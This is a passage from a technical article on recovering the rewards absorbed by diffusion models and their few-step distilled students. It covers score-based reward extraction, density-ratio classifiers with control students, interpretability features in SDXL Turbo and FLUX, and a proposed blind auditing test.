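| U-shaped | 94.9 | 74.5 |
| Medium | 423.1 | 276.1 |
| Large | 388.8 | 267.6 |

On average, the new agents earned 74% as much as agents trained on the true reward. This is stronger evidence than the position of the peak, because an agent also needs useful rewards on the way to the goal.

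For the locomotion tasks, the base model learned from low-scoring recordings and the expert model from expert ones. Nuti and colleagues then steered the base model with the extracted reward. They also applied the same reward, without refitting it, to a better model that was not used in the extraction. The last column gives results for a comparison method, a classifier with the same architecture trained to distinguish base trajectories from expert ones.

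| Model and robot | Unsteered | Extracted reward | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak base, half-cheetah | 30.4 | 31.7 | 30.4 |
| Weak base, hopper | 24.7 | 27.0 | 25.1 |
| Weak base, walker | 28.2 | 38.4 | 28.0 |
| Better model, half-cheetah | 59.4 | 69.3 | 70.8 |
| Better model, hopper | 58.8 | 65.0 | 59.4 |
| Better model, walker | 96.1 | 102.1 | 96.8 |

Steering with the extracted reward improved every result. An exact relative reward would have made the weak base model match the expert, and expert behaviour scores about 100 on this scale. The steered base model averaged only 32.4, so the reward helps but doesn't reproduce most of the difference between the models. Nuti and colleagues also chose the guidance scale separately for each robot, so the experiment doesn't test whether the extracted reward has the right strength.

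The image experiment compared Stable Diffusion with the version that uses Safe Latent Diffusion, the sampling method that steers away from unsafe content. Each model generated one image for each of 4,703 prompts designed to elicit unsafe images. On held-out samples, the extracted reward alone distinguished the two models' outputs with over 90% accuracy. In the published examples, the images with the highest rewards are harmless and those with the lowest are disturbing.

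However, both versions of Stable Diffusion have the same weights, and the safety term was still separate in the sampling code. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method can recover a term from a network that has absorbed it. It could have tested the extracted reward unusually directly, by comparing its gradient with the computable term that Safe Latent Diffusion adds. Nuti and colleagues instead report classification accuracy and example images.

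### Extraction methods since 2023

Later methods mostly extract a reward from a single diffusion policy, a model that generates a robot's next action from its current state. Ji and colleagues assume the expert chooses an action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q is the soft value of taking that action. The score of the policy is then the gradient of Q/α. They train a network that outputs a single number, an energy, and use its gradient as the score, which rules out circular preferences.

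Ji and colleagues also show that if the score is wrong by at most η, the difference in Q/α between two actions in the same state is wrong by at most η times the distance between the actions. With η = 0.1 and actions 2 units apart, the error is at most 0.2. The bound does not cover comparisons between states, because an unknown constant for each state drops out of the gradient.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recovers the reward of individual actions. The method first subtracts the score of a reference policy μ, which describes behaviour without the reward, and fits Q to what remains. It then estimates V, the soft value of each state, from Q and corrects both for the missing constant. The reward is Q(s, a) minus the discounted average of V over the possible next states. The method ran two to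 three times as fast as the fastest competitors on most tasks and recovered rewards at least as well.

In their experiments, μ is a simple distribution, such as a uniform one over all possible actions. An auditor of a reward-trained student could use the base model's score instead, because a uniform μ would make every pattern in the base model's recorded behaviour look like part of the reward.

Both methods train their own networks on expert demonstrations rather than starting from a finished student. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) provides more direct theoretical support for comparing two models. It describes a reward-trained model as learning the original score plus a control term, so subtracting the original score isolates that term. Auditors already compare fine-tuned image models with their base models for another purpose. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) measures how differently the two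 models process inputs related to a concept, to find out whether the fine-tuned model can generate it. This doesn't reveal which reward shaped the model.

No published study appears to have run Nuti and colleagues' method on a distilled student. An auditor could use the method's loss almost unchanged if the student still makes local predictions, as it does after one-pass guidance distillation or reward training with VIDD, but a few-step student needs a different approach.

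### Density ratios for few-step students

Subtracting scores doesn't work for a few-step student, because it outputs jumps between noise levels rather than scores. But its finished samples still have a density, and at zero noise the relative reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the student's density to the base model's.

A classifier can estimate this ratio from samples alone. The following is a proposal, since no published test on a few-step student seems to exist. The auditor generates equal numbers of samples from the base and the student for the same prompts, and trains a classifier to predict the probability D(x) that a sample x came from the student. The best possible prediction is p_student(x) / (p_student(x) + p_base(x)), so

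log[D(x) / (1 − D(x))] = log p_student(x) − log p_base(x).

If the student samples the tilted distribution exactly, the right side is r(x)/α minus a constant. The Gaussian example with base N(0, 2) and reward-trained model N(1, 1) gives these values:

| Sample x | True r/α | Best classifier's D(x) | log[D/(1 − D)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 0 | −1 | 46% | −0.15 |
| −2 | −4 | 4% | −3.15 |
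| −4 | −9 | 0.03% | −8.15 |

The last column is always 0.85 above the true value, so the classifier recovers every difference in reward correctly. In the bottom row, however, only about three out of 10,000 samples near x = −4 come from the student, and the estimate depends entirely on them. An auditor will therefore have the least evidence about the content that a reward penalises most. If the models' outputs hardly overlap, the classifier can distinguish them almost perfectly and still give almost no information about the size of the reward.

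The classifier in Nuti and colleagues' locomotion experiments is the closest existing test, and its results are mixed. It barely changed the weak base model's average, which stayed at 27.8 after rounding, while the extracted reward raised it to 32.4. On the better model, the classifier raised the average from 71.4 to 75.7, compared with 78.8 for the extracted reward. But the experiment used the classifier's gradient for steering, while an auditor mainly needs its values, and a classifier can rank samples well even if its gradient is poor.

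An auditor could instead train a new diffusion model on the student's samples. This model would provide a score at every noise level, so Nuti and colleagues' loss would apply again. Liu and colleagues trained a network of this kind for reward training in *GuidanceNFT*. The new model would make its own errors, so a sensible auditor would train a second one on the base model's samples in the same way and compare the two.

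Another kind of audit provides some evidence that comparing whole sets of samples works on one-step students. In *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried to detect which images the teacher had been trained on. Three existing tests that examine one image at a time worked on the teacher but fell to near chance on its students. When compared as sets, however, the students' images were consistently closer to the teacher's training data than to other images of the same kind. A set of samples can therefore contain information about the teacher that no single image reveals, though recovering a reward also requires a reliable value for each sample.

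### Separating the reward from distillation errors

The classifier detects every difference between the student and the base, whether or not the reward caused it. Few-step students lose variety even without a reward. On COCO captions, Gandikota and Bau measured an FID of 15.5 for a four-step student distilled from Stable Diffusion XL by distribution matching, compared with 12.7 for the original model. Skipping the student's first step lowered its FID to 10.1. A classifier could learn to recognise such a student by its lack of variety, and this could be mistaken for the effect of a reward.

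Another Gaussian example shows how misleading that could be. Suppose the base is N(0, 2) and few-step distillation alone shrinks it to N(0, 1.5). The developer then adds a reward with r/α = x/2, which always favours larger values. The finished student is N(0.75, 1.5). Comparing it with the base gives

x/2 − x²/12 + constant,

which peaks at x = 3. The auditor would conclude that the reward penalises values above 3, when in fact it never stops rising.

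The remedy is a control student, distilled in the same way but without the reward. The logarithm of the density ratio splits into two parts:

log(p_student / p_base) = log(p_student / p_control) + log(p_control / p_base).

The control is N(0, 1.5), and comparing the finished student with it gives exactly x/2. A developer who follows Jacq and colleagues' two-phase method already has a control, because the method freezes a copy of the student before reward training. An outside auditor would have to obtain that copy or distil a control from the base, which requires knowing the developer's method and settings. Training several controls with different random seeds would show how large a difference arises by chance.

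The control must also have the same guidance scale. *Reward-Instruct* (2025) describes classifier-free guidance as an implicit reward for matching the prompt, so a control with weaker guidance would make the recovered reward appear to favour prompt-following. *Reward-Instruct* also argues that the reward term can dominate few-step training and make distillation secondary. When a developer trains for reward and distillation at once, the reward may change which distillation errors occur, and then no control can completely separate the reward's effects from those errors.

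### Concepts inside distilled models

Researchers can look for the absorbed term inside the student instead of comparing outputs. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that expresses another network's intermediate values as a sum of a few items from a large learned list. These items, called features, often correspond to things people can name.

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a distilled version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs one to four steps. They recorded what four of its blocks computed during one-step sampling on 1.5 million prompts, and learned 5,120 features per block. Without further training, the same features described most of what happens in four-step sampling and in the original 20-step model.

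To test whether the features affect the picture, they ran the student from the same starting noise on pairs of prompts, such as one for a pig and one for a bunny, and moved features from one run to the other. Across nine kinds of edit, this generally gave a better balance between making the requested change and preserving the rest of the picture than moving individual neurons did. Deleting objects was the exception, because the object often moved elsewhere in the picture. One block mostly affected details and another mostly colour and style.

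Surkov and colleagues could edit SDXL Turbo, which runs without CFG, by simply adding a feature. In the original model with CFG, adding the feature to both branches weakened the effect, so they added it to the conditional branch and subtracted it from the unconditional one. This difference follows from the CFG formula. If the feature changes a branch's prediction by δ, adding it to both branches changes the guided prediction by δ, while the second method changes it by (2w − 1)δ. At w = 5 that is nine times as much, an amplification that isn't available in the student because it has no second branch.

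*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko et al., 2025) applied the same tool to FLUX.1-schnell. A few directions dominate that model's intermediate values, and rescaling reduced the share of features that never became active from over 99% to under 30%. The resulting features were easier to interpret than individual neurons, but editing images with them had limited success. A feature for anime style changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person", and subtracting features removed only small details.

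The adapters that Gandikota and Bau moved from Stable Diffusion XL to four of its students, including concept sliders for attributes such as age, provide evidence from the weights. The table shows how much each adapter changed the CLIP score, in percent:

| Model | Age | Smile | Muscular | Lego | Watercolour style | Crayon style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4 | 19.7 | 34.6 | 32.2 | 34.3 | 32.7 |
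| DMD | 17.8 | 21.4 | 26.7 | 26.8 | 31.4 | 27.8 |
| Latent consistency | 27.1 | 19.5 | 33.8 | 26.0 | 29.6 | 24.7 |
| Turbo | 19.0 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 30.3 | 27.5 | 29.5 |
| Lightning | 24.8 | 14.0 | 33.2 | 29.7 | 39.2 | 32.5 |

Adapters trained on the original model have an average effect on each student that is between 87% and 103% of their effect on the original. In the published examples, adapters trained on students also worked on the original model. This reverse test excludes the latent consistency model because Gandikota and Bau had difficulty training adapters on it.

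All three studies show that concepts such as age and anime style remain represented in distilled models and that people can edit them, but none shows that a student stores its guidance or reward as a separate part. In the Gaussian student, at zero noise and w = 3, the whole score is 3y − 2x, while the unguided conditional score is y − x. Both "concepts", x and y, are still there with editable weights, but guidance has changed both weights, and neither contains guidance alone. A large student could likewise have absorbed guidance as slightly stronger responses across thousands of ordinary features, which would fit the finding that the original model's features and the student's are largely the same.

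Shabalin and colleagues suggest comparing FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1-schnell with crosscoders, which learn a single list of features for two models and can reveal features that only one of them has. Because FLUX.1-dev has already absorbed guidance, this comparison would mainly show the effects of few-step training. A better way to look for guidance would be to run FLUX.1-dev on the same noisy images at guidance scales of 1 and 3.5 and see which features change. The weights are identical in both runs, so every change would come from the scale input.

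### A recovery test with known rewards

A convincing test would start from students whose rewards are known and ask auditors to recover them blind. The following design is a proposal.

The organisers first need students with a known reward strength, which the training settings alone don't provide. They can make one by drawing many samples from a control student, keeping each with a probability proportional to exp(r/α), and training a new student on the kept samples. In the warehouse example with a collision penalty of k = 500 and α = 10, they would keep every trip on the short route and 35% of those on the long one, which gives the planner's 74% share of short trips. A second group of students should come from practical methods such as reward-guided consistency distillation. The organisers should also include some students with no reward and some with only stronger guidance, so that they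 can count false alarms.

Auditors would then work with different levels of access:

| Access | What an auditor could hope to recover |
|---|---|
| The student's outputs | Whether they score unusually well on a reward the auditor already suspects |
| Also the student's weights | Features or weights that might carry the reward |
| Also the base model | The total change, including distillation errors |
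| Also a control student | r/α, up to a constant for each prompt |
| Also one known unit, such as one point per second of travel | The collision penalty and α separately |

The organisers would score the recovered reward by the share of same-prompt sample pairs that the auditor ranks correctly. To assess the recovered strength, they would plot the auditor's r/α against the true value. A slope of 1 is correct, and a slope of 2 means the auditor overestimated the strength by a factor of two.

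Many rewards agree on most images, so the ranking test has to focus on pairs where they disagree. *IDRF* (2026) trained a four-step image generator with CLIP similarity as its only reward, but the student also beat its guided 128-step reference on three other reward models. On ImageReward, for example, it scored 0.88, compared with −0.73 for the reference. An auditor who checked only which scores had risen would have wrongly named those three rewards along with CLIP. With the distillation part of the loss removed, training on the same CLIP reward gave an ImageReward score of only −0.49, so a small rise in a score doesn't rule out a reward either.

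Auditors should also predict what the student will do on inputs they haven't examined. In the warehouse, several combinations of k and α explain the 74% share about equally well. Suppose a new short route saves only 5 seconds and adds 2 percentage points of collision risk, and the base planner again uses both routes equally:

| Recovered penalty k | Recovered α | Predicted share on the new short route |
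|---|---|---|
| 220 | 15 | 51% |
| 500 (true) | 10 | 38% |
| 780 | 5 | 11% |

The auditor commits to a prediction before the organisers run the planner. If the planner is a few-step student, it would need to accept new maps as input, because otherwise producing the new route would require new training.

As a further test, auditors who claim to have found where a student stores its reward would delete or reverse that part without using the control student. If they are right, the edited student's outputs should match the control's on new prompts, still in four steps, and changing other parts of the same size should not have this effect.
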